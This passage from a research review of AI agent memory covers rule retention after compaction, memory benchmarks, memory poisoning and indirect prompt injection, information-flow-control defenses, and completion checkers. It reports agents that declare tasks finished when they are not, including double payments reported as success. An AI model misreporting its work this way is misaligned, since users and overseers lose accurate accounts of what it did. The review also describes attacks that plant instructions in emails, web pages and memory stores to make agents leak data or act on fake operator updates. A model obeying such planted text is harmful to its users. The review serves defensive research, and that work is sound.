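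Wang and colleagues' extractor runs automatically after each user message. It uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find instructions that should still apply later in the session and adds them to a separate list. When the harness compacts the history, it places this list after the summary. The extractor needed at most about 13 seconds for a 100,000-token history. The model then chose the answer that followed the rule 93–96% of the time. The extractor was least reliable with rules about actions, such as not sending emails, and kept 88% of them. It has no step for removing a rule from the list, so an agent might keep waiting for approval after the user has given it.

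Chen's version, constraint pinning, stores rules in a protected part of the context and inserts them word for word after each compaction. This used only about 47 tokens and brought violations to 0% in all seven models. It also didn't make three of the models overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the policy was just in the history. Pinning may have done better than repetition did in the inbox experiment partly because Chen's agents made a single decision soon after compaction, while Wang and colleagues' agent kept working from a summary that could describe deletion as its task. Pinning also requires someone or something to identify the rule first.

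A later message can still override a pinned rule. When an attacker placed a fake "operator policy update" in the recent context, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labeling the pinned rule as impossible to override reduced the rate only to 10%, because the model had no reliable way to tell the real operator from the fake one. Santos-Grueiro recommends that the harness confirm before each model call that all active rules fit in the context, and stop if they don't. The harness should also check the proposed action against those rules.

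## Whether stored memories help or mislead the agent

Memory helps an agent within a single task. When Dao and colleagues had small models answer research questions without any record of their earlier steps, accuracy was consistently low. But memory kept for months also accumulates outdated facts, and in several recent experiments agents did better with no memory.

### What memory benchmarks measure

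The best-known benchmarks test recall. LoCoMo pairs very long, multi-session conversations with questions about them. Some questions require combining facts from several sessions, and others have no answer in the conversation, so the agent should decline to answer. LongMemEval is similar but uses chats between a user and an assistant, in which the user explicitly changes some facts.

Ding and colleagues point out that these tests don't check whether the agent should have stored a fact, may act on it, or can delete it on request. A high score also doesn't prove that the memory worked, since a model can answer correctly with the wrong evidence in its context. In one set of tests Ding and colleagues cite, agents often answered wrongly despite having the right fact in context. In another, agents violated a user's earlier correction most of the time, even when they had retrieved it.

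Other benchmarks test whether memory improves later actions. MemoryArena links tasks across sessions, so what the agent learns in one should change its behavior in the next. LifelongAgentBench measures whether earlier tasks help or harm performance on later ones. Both are closer to real use, but neither checks whether the agent was allowed to reuse what it had stored. OSWorld and AppWorld, which test agents on realistic computer tasks, reset everything after each task, so no memory builds up.

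A third group of benchmarks tests how systems handle updates. The FactConsolidation part of MemoryAgentBench uses a numbered list of facts in which later statements replace earlier ones. MEME tests whether a change to one entry carries over to the entries that depend on it, which the tested systems managed only 3% of the time. These benchmarks usually score answers about the changed facts and seldom score what the agent does next. Ding and colleagues coded twelve benchmarks of all these kinds in detail, and none scored whether an agent could recover after acting on a bad memory.

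Most of these tests also include a question that points to the relevant memory. TriggerBench checks whether an agent applies a stored constraint without such a cue, as Summer Yue's agent had to, and finds that this is far harder for agents.

### Products, files and full history

Mem0, Zep and Letta all sell memory systems, and they disagree about how well the systems work. In its 2025 paper, Mem0 reported LoCoMo scores of about 67% for its standard system, 68% for its graph version and 66% for Zep. The model scored about 73% when given the whole conversation, although this was slower and used many more tokens.

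Zep replied that Mem0 had set up Zep's product incorrectly. Zep first claimed a score of 84% and later corrected it to 75%, while Mem0's own recalculation gave Zep 58%. Letta then reported 74% for an agent that kept the conversations in ordinary files and searched them. After corrections, Zep's scores ranged from 58% to 75%, a wider gap than any between the competing products in Mem0's paper. LoCoMo's conversations also fit easily into a modern context window, so the benchmark's results are weak evidence about histories that don't fit.

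*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark comparison by researchers outside these companies. It tests whether an assistant notices that new information has made an old memory invalid when nobody says so. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should stop assuming that the user will cycle this week, even though the second message doesn't mention cycling.

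The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in chat histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the old and new messages concern the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. The assistant then faces three tests:

- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a request with a false premise, such as "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"
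- an ordinary request, such as for a commute plan for this week

These are some of the results, in percent. The first number in each pair is for changes to the same thing, and the second is for changes that affect something else:

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
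| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Chao and colleagues tested five existing memory systems, and only LightMem beat the same model without a memory system. Mem0 gave about four fewer correct answers in 1,200 than the plain model. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the memory systems, because the longest histories didn't fit in GPT-4o-mini's context, and Chao and colleagues shortened them but kept both relevant sessions. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model. A memory system that misses implied changes may still be good at ordinary recall.

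LightMem's records show that it retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. Even when it had that information, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the false-premise requests. When it first stored the new information, it usually found the old memory too, but marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update.

CUPMem makes this decision when new information arrives. A model looks for older memories that the change might affect, including ones on other topics, and marks each as current, replaced, outdated or unresolved. Only current memories can support an answer. CUPMem greatly improved results on the first two tests, but helped much less on ordinary requests. Chao and colleagues built both CUPMem and the benchmark, so the system needs testing on other benchmarks. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar approach that also updates the validity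 of memories that depend on an outdated one and keeps the old memories as history.

Some STALE scenarios require a bold inference. In one example, a user who had settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a dry heat wave, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be traveling, so a score below 100% doesn't always reflect bad judgment. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and current ones may do better.

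### When outdated memory is worse than none

An agent that fails to retire old memories can end up worse off than one that remembers nothing. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured this with simulated agents that had to choose a tool for each task. Each run had 160 tasks in four equal phases. At first, the tools that had worked before kept working. In the third phase the rules reversed without warning, and the remembered choices became wrong. These are the success rates in that phase:

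| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Append-only (keep everything) | 0.210 |
| Last write wins (a new success replaces the old entry) | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.796 |
| TEPA (retire contradicted entries) | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because it kept supplying the old choice and the agent followed it. Without memory, the agent used its default method, which was right about 31% of the time. Replacing old entries didn't help here because this version stored only successes, and the agent had no new ones to store as long as it followed the outdated advice and failed.

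TEPA files each memory under a key, such as the type of task. It counts the later observations that support the memory (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*), and estimates how likely the memory is to be valid:

*q* = (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA retires a memory if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the memory's recent success rate falls below 0.34. The second rule matters for a memory with a long record of success, because after ten successes it would take 25 failures to bring *q* below 0.3. If the recent rate covers the last three outcomes, two failures are enough to retire the memory. On average, TEPA failed two of the 40 tasks in the reversal phase, mostly soon after the change. Retired entries stay in an archive, and the system can restore them if the facts change back. With retirement switched off, the success rate fell to 0.211.

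These agents were simple programs with fixed rules, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent trusts its memory completely. A language model might notice the problem. Retiring entries isn't the only solution. When new facts arrived as direct statements in MemoryAgentBench, last-write-wins scored 0.890, the same as TEPA, while append-only scored 0.583. In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that also checked new memories before using them tied overall with using no memory.

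TEPA depends on filing memories under the right keys. When 20% of the keys were wrong, its success rate after the reversal dropped to 0.777. It also scored 0.040 on questions that required combining several facts. On a history of about 262,000 tokens, it scored 0, while append-only memory scored 0.350.

Language models sometimes follow outdated memories even when the correct one is next to them. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two small models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When an outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% with Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

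The invented updates make the test harder than most real cases. One statement says Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one says Thomas Kyd did. Beaumarchais did write the play, so the models may have relied on what they learned in training rather than on the older memory. The larger, newer model also did much better, and current frontier models may rarely make this mistake.

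Retrieving more text also lowered accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, even though that text always included the current fact. This is a problem for designs like Mem0's, which keep every version of a fact and retrieve many records at once. In the earlier example of a customer who moved from Elm Street to Oak Road, an agent that retrieves both addresses might still send the coffee to the old one.

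Ding and colleagues collect further cases from 2026 in which simpler approaches won:

- In a benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, keeping recent history in the context window beat several purpose-built memory systems.
- Hajimiri and colleagues gave web agents equal token budgets. An agent without added memory matched or beat agents that stored memories, skills or workflows.
- In a third study, a model repeatedly consolidated its notes. The notes helped at first, but after enough rounds the agent did worse than with no memory.
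- Kwon found that a note that kept an outdated conclusion but dropped its source was worse than an empty memory, because the agent could no longer correct it.

The first of these is evidence that full records work better than processed ones, not that forgetting helps. The last two suggest that consolidation causes part of the harm, so keeping the original text should help.

### Authority collapse

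Consolidation can also make a true memory dangerous by removing the limits on its use. Suppose an email from a stranger mentions that the user lives in Seattle. The agent stores "The user lives in Seattle", just as it would if the user had said so, and weeks later uses the note to update the user's profile. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. The stored claim may be correct, but the stranger's email didn't give the agent permission to act on it.

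The researchers built 350 pairs of customer-service histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task. The user stated the claim in one history, while in the other it came from a tool result, an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never confirmed it. Seven models then turned these histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, most adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta. The researchers did not test the products themselves.

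Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, GPT-5.5 with instructions from Mem0's older design, avoided it only by storing none of the 350 unconfirmed claims. On average, the models gave an unconfirmed claim too much authority in 17.8% of cases, left it out in 74.0%, and stored it with its limits intact in 8.2%. When they stored such a claim, they removed its limits about two-thirds of the time.

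When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim so that the models would keep it, the rate of collapse rose to 55.8%. The rate fell to 9.9% when they told the models to record who made the claim and whether the user had agreed, and the number of claims the models stored barely changed.

Zhan and colleagues then gave agents memories without a source and asked them to do the later task. The agents took the action in 50.3% of cases where they lacked authority and 49.4% of cases where they had it, so they could not tell the two apart. Describing the source in the text of the memory reduced unauthorized actions only to 40.5%. A separate label reduced them to 5.8%, and the label and description together to 2.7%. A general warning that memories might be unreliable reduced authorized and unauthorized actions equally.

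A memory is labeled "authorized" if its claim came from the user, "attested" if it came from the assistant, and "unendorsed" if it came from a tool. A model finds the message that supports each memory, and a fixed rule assigns the label based on who wrote that message. In a test of the whole process with Gemini 3.1 Pro, agents without labels took 59 unauthorized actions in 350 cases (16.9%), while agents with labels took none. The agents completed about 40% of authorized tasks with or without labels.

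Zero in 350 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, and other models may follow labels less reliably. GPT-5.4 mini took unauthorized actions in 33.1% of cases even with correct labels and no description of the source. A harness that checked the label before allowing an action wouldn't depend on the model to follow it. The fixed rule is also crude, because if a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the claims in it could count as the user's own.

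### Six questions for any stored item

The labels address the first of the questions, mentioned earlier, that Ding and colleagues ask about any stored item. Here are all six, applied to the customer's old delivery address:

| Property | Question | 12 Elm Street |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits it to influence an action? | The customer gave it for deliveries |
| Scope | Whose tasks does it apply to, and when? | This customer's orders until the move |
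| Mutability | Can anyone revise or replace it? | Yes, Oak Road should replace it |
| Provenance | Where did it come from? | The customer's message on day 1 |
| Recoverability | Can the agent undo decisions based on it? | Only for parcels that it can still redirect |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a command? | A detail to use in orders, not a command to order |

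Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, but only 66 deal with forgetting it and 27 with rollback. None of those 27 reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption or what resources it takes. Authority was the least studied property, with 72 works. The survey is not exhaustive, but Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on correction and control, so its counts probably understate the imbalance. However, the share of works that cover forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

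Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol to test these neglected abilities. A memory system receives a series of events, such as a restart that repeats an earlier write, a withdrawn permission, a request to delete something, or a disagreement between two people over a value. It then answers neutral questions about the current state, and ordinary code checks the answers.

The protocol gives two scores. One counts duties the system has to carry out, such as recording a deletion or reporting a conflict. The other counts checks that it hasn't leaked deleted or private information. An empty memory passes every leak check, so a single combined score would reward systems that remember nothing. The pilot used nine scenarios, with the small Qwen2.5-7B reading the memories:

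| System | Duties met (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that follows the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Full history | 7 | 40 |
| Most recent events | 7 | 40 |
| Search by similarity | 7 | 40 |
| Imitation of Mem0's fact extraction | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0's software package | 3 | 36 |

The three systems that kept the original text did equally well, which suggests that retrieval was not the problem. They could usually identify whether something had been deleted, but often couldn't identify which permissions were current. Extracting facts made this worse because it discarded details such as the permission attached to an event.

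Ding and colleagues conclude that memory systems need explicit fields for permissions, deletions and conflicts, but their pilot is too small to establish this. The other models that read the full history had at most 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model might work out the current permissions from the same text. The team also hasn't tested Mem0 with the missing fields added.

### When memory pays

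Whether memory is worth having depends on how often it is out of date and how well the agent would do without it. Let *A* be the agent's success rate when the relevant memory is current, *B* the rate when it is outdated, and *N* the rate with no memory. If a share *r* of tasks involve an outdated memory, having a memory raises the success rate as long as:

*r* < (*A* − *N*)/(*A* − *B*)

The TEPA results show how much this threshold can vary. Suppose that append-only memory succeeds 95% of the time when it is current, and at its measured post-reversal rate (*B*) when it is outdated. In the tool-choice test, the agent succeeded 31% of the time without memory (*N*) and 21% with outdated memory, so memory would help until about 87% of tasks involved outdated entries. In the preference test, the rates were 84% and 14%, and the threshold would be about 14%. An agent should therefore be much more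 careful with memories of things it can easily find out again, such as a preference the user has just stated or a file it can reread.

No experiment covered here measures all four quantities for a current model in realistic work. A suitable test would run the same agent through a long series of linked tasks, once each with no memory, its full history, plain files and a memory product. During the tasks, the researchers would change a known share of the facts, stating some changes directly and only implying others, as in STALE. Every version would need the same token budget, including the tokens used to write and consolidate memories.

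To find out which memories cause harm, the researchers could repeat a failed step with one retrieved memory removed. They should count unauthorized actions separately, because an agent that acts on a stranger's claim may still complete its task. A memory product would justify its cost if it kept outperforming plain files as the share of changed facts rose. If both began to do worse than the no-memory agent at the same share of changed facts, the product would offer no extra protection against outdated facts.

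## Whether memory can be protected from planted content

Memories can also be wrong because somebody planted them. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, document or message, and a model that reads the text follows them as if they came from its user. Ding and colleagues point out that if an agent forgets everything between tasks, its designer can argue that it is safe in each task as long as the current prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorized. This argument fails for an agent with lasting memory, because text it saved months ago can affect a session in which nobody is attacking it.

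*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context.

### Two ways in

Some attackers can write to the memory store directly. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, adds entries that the agent retrieves when a chosen trigger appears in a request. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports an end-to-end success rate of 62.6%, although fewer than 0.1% of the entries were poisoned and normal performance fell by less than 1%. A later attack, MINJA, works without write access. The attacker sends the agent ordinary queries that lead it to save misleading records, which it later retrieves for another user.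 MINJA succeeded 76.8% of the time on average, but it works only if the attacker and the victim share a memory.

In the other route, the agent itself saves hostile text it encounters during normal work, so the attack needs no shared memory. One example is the web agent described earlier, which stored instructions from a manipulated product page. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested that attack on copies of a shopping site, a forum and a classified-ads site. The planted text took effect in a later task on a different site. The agent was allowed to use that site for the later task, so confining it to the current task's site would not have helped.

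In about 280 pairs of tasks, the most effective attack in tests without technical faults made GPT-5.2 take the attacker's action 22.3% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 19.5% and GPT-5-mini 4.6%. When the researchers dropped clicks and garbled typed text, the rate for GPT-5-mini reached 32.5%. They attribute the increase to "frustration", but the planted instruction in that test was written to take effect when the agent ran into trouble, and the agent had more than twice as many steps to follow it in. The agents were also weak, completing at most 17% of their tasks even without an attack. The researchers chose related tasks and put the poisoned record straight into the prompt, so these rates don't account for the chance that an agent never retrieves it.

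Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured saving, retrieval and use separately. They hid text in news articles, code, legal filings and other documents to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. Some of these memories concerned the user's beliefs or preferences, and others concerned how an agent should act. These are the results in percent when the model managed its own memory:

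| Model | Saved false preferences | Saved false guidance on actions | Acted on the guidance in related tasks, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 60 |

End to end, the attack worked in 3–66% of related agent tasks and at most 5% of unrelated ones. Claude resisted it mainly by refusing to save the false memory. Once a false memory was in its context, Claude still followed it most of the time.

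Deployed products are vulnerable too. Pulipaka and colleagues tested live web services with 25 attacks that had succeeded in their experiments. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Because the researchers picked successful attacks, these figures don't estimate how often a typical attack would work. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which malicious instructions persisted across sessions in Google's Gemini. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, the security group Unit 42 built a similar proof of concept in which a web page planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent then leaked later conversations without the user's knowledge.

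### After the agent saves the text

What happens next depends heavily on the memory system. Yang and colleagues added hostile text to one tool result in the first session of a series, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, first with a simple attack and then with one that another model had refined for each system. All figures are percentages:

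| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks it affected | Later tasks affected by the refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 44 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 30 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 46 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 21 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 9 |

Graphiti stored the text almost every time but often didn't return it, because its searches return short facts about relations, not the full record. Mem0 sometimes lost the text when it extracted facts. Neither design was meant as a security measure.

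An agent can also multiply planted text by acting on a false memory and saving a record of what it did. The store then contains a second memory that appears to confirm the first. With the refined attack on A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that returned planted content included such a later record. Deleting only the original entry would leave these later records in place.

The attack was weaker in a test that mixed different kinds of tasks and first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. It affected none of the later tasks with Letta and 5.3% of them with Memora. But because each run included many tasks, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs with Memora.

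### Checks on writing and retrieval

The simplest defense is to tell the model not to save memories because a document asks it to. Pulipaka and colleagues optimized such a warning and then let the attacker adapt to it. The original attack got a false preference into Kimi's memory 6.2% of the time, but the adapted one succeeded 64.6% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 1.2% to 15.2%, while Claude and Gemini stayed at zero. The warning has little downside, since the models still saved memories when users asked them to, but developers can't assume it will protect every model.

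Combining a simpler warning with markers around outside content worked better for Kimi, where each attack succeeded about 3% of the time. With DeepSeek, the adapted attack still succeeded 56.4% of the time. A separate model that scanned documents was good at locating planted text, but this adds a model call for each document. Shah and Kathrotia also warn that attackers can target any model that reads untrusted text, including one used to check it.

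Stricter designs, such as the one in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), keep untrusted new memories apart from trusted memory until the runtime promotes them to structured entries with little authority. The drawback is that the agent can't freely write trusted notes in its own words. For code, a harness could require a new skill to pass tests before saving it. However, code that passes can still contain a vulnerability, and office tasks rarely have tests.

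Checks made when an agent saves a memory also miss entries that look harmless at that point. *MemPoison* (2026) found that existing checks became much weaker once attacks went beyond direct corruption of memory. Some entries did harm only when the agent retrieved several together, or when a later event triggered them. A check at retrieval could examine the entries together, alongside the current task, but it would delay every search and might remove useful memories. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the memory manager retrieved planted memories for at least 90% of related requests, so filtering by relevance alone isn't enough.

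Giving each user a separate memory store blocks attacks like MINJA, but it also stops users from sharing lessons. It doesn't protect against planted content on a web page that the user's own agent reads. Source labels help more against such content, but the harness has to assign them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line got past a simple check that relied on statements about the source inside a tool's output. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this.

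### Rules on what untrusted data may influence

Most of these checks try to recognize hostile text. Information flow control instead limits what any untrusted text can do, whether or not it looks hostile. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

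Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One rule allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if no untrusted data influenced them. Another allows the agent to send information only to people with permission to read it.

Applied naively, the first rule would block almost everything after the agent read its first email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the model only their names. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The main model calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the emails stored in the variable, then sends the summary without seeing its text. A hostile email could distort the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or start another action.

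Sometimes the main model needs information from an email, such as whether it asks for a meeting. FIDES can limit the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker might still cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry new instructions, so a policy can allow the answer to influence an action.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none did, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

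| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for the ordinary agent with checks. With OpenAI's o1 model, its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from about 8 points to 16, so better models should reduce the loss in completed tasks. Some of the loss will remain, because a task such as "read this bill and pay it" requires the agent to do what the policy forbids.

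The perfect security result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real developer wouldn't know where attacks will come from. The tests also covered only single sessions. *MemLineage* (2026) extends the idea to memory by attaching the label to the saved entry, so the label persists into later sessions. It could run underneath FIDES.

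*RTBAS* (2025) tries to preserve more of the agent's usefulness by passing on only the labels of data that matter for the next step. It judges which data are relevant either by asking a language model or by using the model's attention. The system then redacts the rest, so data wrongly judged irrelevant can't secretly influence the agent. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack that violated the policy and reduced completed tasks by less than 2%. Its policies and set-up differ from those of FIDES, so their losses in usefulness aren't directly comparable.

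### The label on a summary

Text in memory is harder to label because software keeps merging and rewriting it. Suppose a user tells an agent to find a hotel for at most €150 a night and to ask before booking. The agent reads several web pages, one of which contains a hidden instruction, and the harness then compacts the user's request and the pages into one summary.

If the summary takes the lowest trust level of its sources, the user's rules become as untrusted as the web pages. The harness then has to block the booking even after the user approves it, because the context contains untrusted text. If the summary takes a higher level, the hidden instruction becomes as trusted as the user's rules.

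The first option gets worse as memory grows. If a share *u* of items is untrusted and a summary draws on *n* independent items, the chance that the whole summary becomes untrusted is:

1 − (1 − *u*)^*n*

If 2% of items are untrusted, the chance of including at least one is 64% for 50 items and 98% for 200. *AgentKernel* (2026) therefore calls labels for whole sessions sound but "unusable".

The second option is dangerous even for agents without a memory feature. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traced hostile text through the compaction summaries of released coding agents to actions the agents carried out. It argues that summarizers inherently lose provenance when they flatten text, leaving no point at which to intervene. That is true when a single summary covers the whole window, but a harness can divide the text before summarizing it.

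Shah and Kathrotia list four ways out along these lines, and the limited answers in FIDES offer a fifth:

| Approach | In the hotel example | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize trusted and untrusted text separately | One summary has the user's rules, the other has the hotels | The agent still needs the untrusted summary to choose |
| Label each claim | "Ask before booking" is trusted; "€120 a night" is not | A model may match a claim to the wrong source |
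| Mask old tool results | The harness hides the pages and keeps the user's words | The agent may have to read the pages again |
| Keep untrusted results in variables | The agent handles the pages without seeing their text | The agent can't reason freely about the text |
| Limit the answer | A second model returns one of eight hotel names | An attacker can still make its own hotel win |

Choosing one of eight hotels passes on at most three bits, so planted text could bias the choice but could not order a payment to a stranger. Labels for separate claims are more flexible, but *AgentKernel* acknowledges that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources. It still uses labels, with separate operating-system limits on the agent's tools in case a label is wrong.

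Some tasks need untrusted information to influence an action, so the system must have a way to allow it. In *SafeFlow* (2026), the labels on such information keep spreading until a fixed rule confirms that the task needs the action and that its target is authorized. A model's explanation can't clear a label. A harness could also ask the user for approval, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to fatigue.

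### Whether it is safer to forget

The simplest defense is to save nothing between sessions, so that planted memories can't carry over from one to the next. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that aggressively saving and retrieving memories improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

But if the agent forgot everything between sessions, the user would have to repeat preferences and the agent would redo work. In the MemoryDojo test with about 50 earlier conversations, the agents answered 64–77% of questions about those conversations correctly. An agent that had deleted them would have had little information to answer from. Forgetting between sessions also wouldn't stop hostile text from passing through a compaction summary within a long session, or remove instructions from a file that the agent reads again.

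Letting memories expire is a compromise. Dao and colleagues found that fading out rarely used memories made poisoning attacks within a task less successful, though only with small models. Expiry based on age alone would have to be quick, because in MemoryDojo's tests with mixed tasks but no earlier conversations, planted text in Letta still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

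A more selective policy would keep what the user said and discard facts from outside sources when the task ends. The hotel agent would remember the €150 limit but not the web pages, which it could read again. The loss is small when information is easy to find again, but much larger for an agent whose job is to build up knowledge from outside documents. The policy also requires reliable labels, so merged summaries would still be a problem.

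### A test with attackers who adapt

A defense that stops known attacks may fail once attackers know how it works, as Kimi's results show. In a convincing test, attackers would know which defense the agent uses and be able to revise their text over many rounds. They should also be able to target the models that write summaries, assign labels and screen memories, and to plant entries that look harmless alone but become harmful when combined later. Researchers would run series of tasks like MemoryDojo's, with compaction switched on and memories that have already been consolidated several times.

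Tests would compare each defense with an unprotected agent and with an agent that has no memory between sessions. They would mainly measure unauthorized actions and completed tasks, but they should also record how often untrusted text ended up with a trusted label. This last figure matters most for information flow control, because policy code that enforces its rules perfectly can still allow a harmful action if the label is wrong.

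A defense also needs to be tested many times, because even if no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts with no successes. The evidence for a defense would be strong if it met that standard, if attackers did no better with more rounds, and if the protected agent still completed clearly more tasks than the one without memory.

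## Whether progress can be checked and mistakes undone

An agent can report that it has finished a task when the files, inbox or calendar show that it hasn't. In a test of StateAct, the harness that lets a model read files and application data with code, the agent imported events into a calendar and declared the task complete. A file in the Downloads folder contained all 14 events, but the calendar's own store contained only 8. In Li's payment tests, agents also reported success in most of the runs where they had paid twice.

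### An independent check before finishing

StateAct caught the missing events because its harness starts a second agent, with an empty context, to check the work when the first agent tries to finish. This checker receives the user's instruction word for word and can run commands and read files, but it can't use the file editor. It doesn't receive the first agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a confident but mistaken account can't influence it.

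The checker must find the result where the user asked for it. A complete file in Downloads doesn't count if the user wanted the events in the calendar. If the checker finds a gap, it sends the agent back to fix it, up to three times.

Yang and colleagues compared the checker's final verdicts with the benchmark's own scoring on the 105 tasks (out of 108) that reached this check:

| Checker's verdict | Fully correct tasks | Other tasks |
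|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

About 29% of the tasks that passed the final check were fully correct, compared with 28% of all these tasks, so a pass meant very little. The check was more useful while tasks were still in progress. It sent 28 tasks back at least once, and 6 of them ended up fully correct. Without the check, the success rate fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a loss of four tasks, which is small enough that a rerun might change it.

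The checker is good at finding missing files, unsaved edits and results in the wrong place. It usually misses wrong values, because a second reader of the same source tends to repeat the first reader's mistake. Wrong values and misread instructions were the main cause of 38 of the 79 imperfect results. Only 14 came from errors of the kind the checker should have caught.

The checker can still catch a wrong value if the environment contains evidence against it. In a task with 40 sales leads, the checker rejected one lead's status because the agent had taken it from an outdated record. The agent found a newer email and corrected the entry.

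### Recording progress only after a check

A check at the end comes late if the agent made its mistake 200 steps earlier. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, check progress throughout the task instead. One component plans a subtask, another carries it out, and a verifier examines the result. Only the verifier's decision can change the official record of progress, which has three parts. In one test, the agent had to extract an image from a document and set it as the desktop wallpaper:

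| Part of the state | What it holds | In the wallpaper task |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the agent must achieve, with a status for each item | The image exists as a file |
| Useful values | Details that later steps need | The file's location |
| Verified evidence | What the verifier found | Command output that shows the file |

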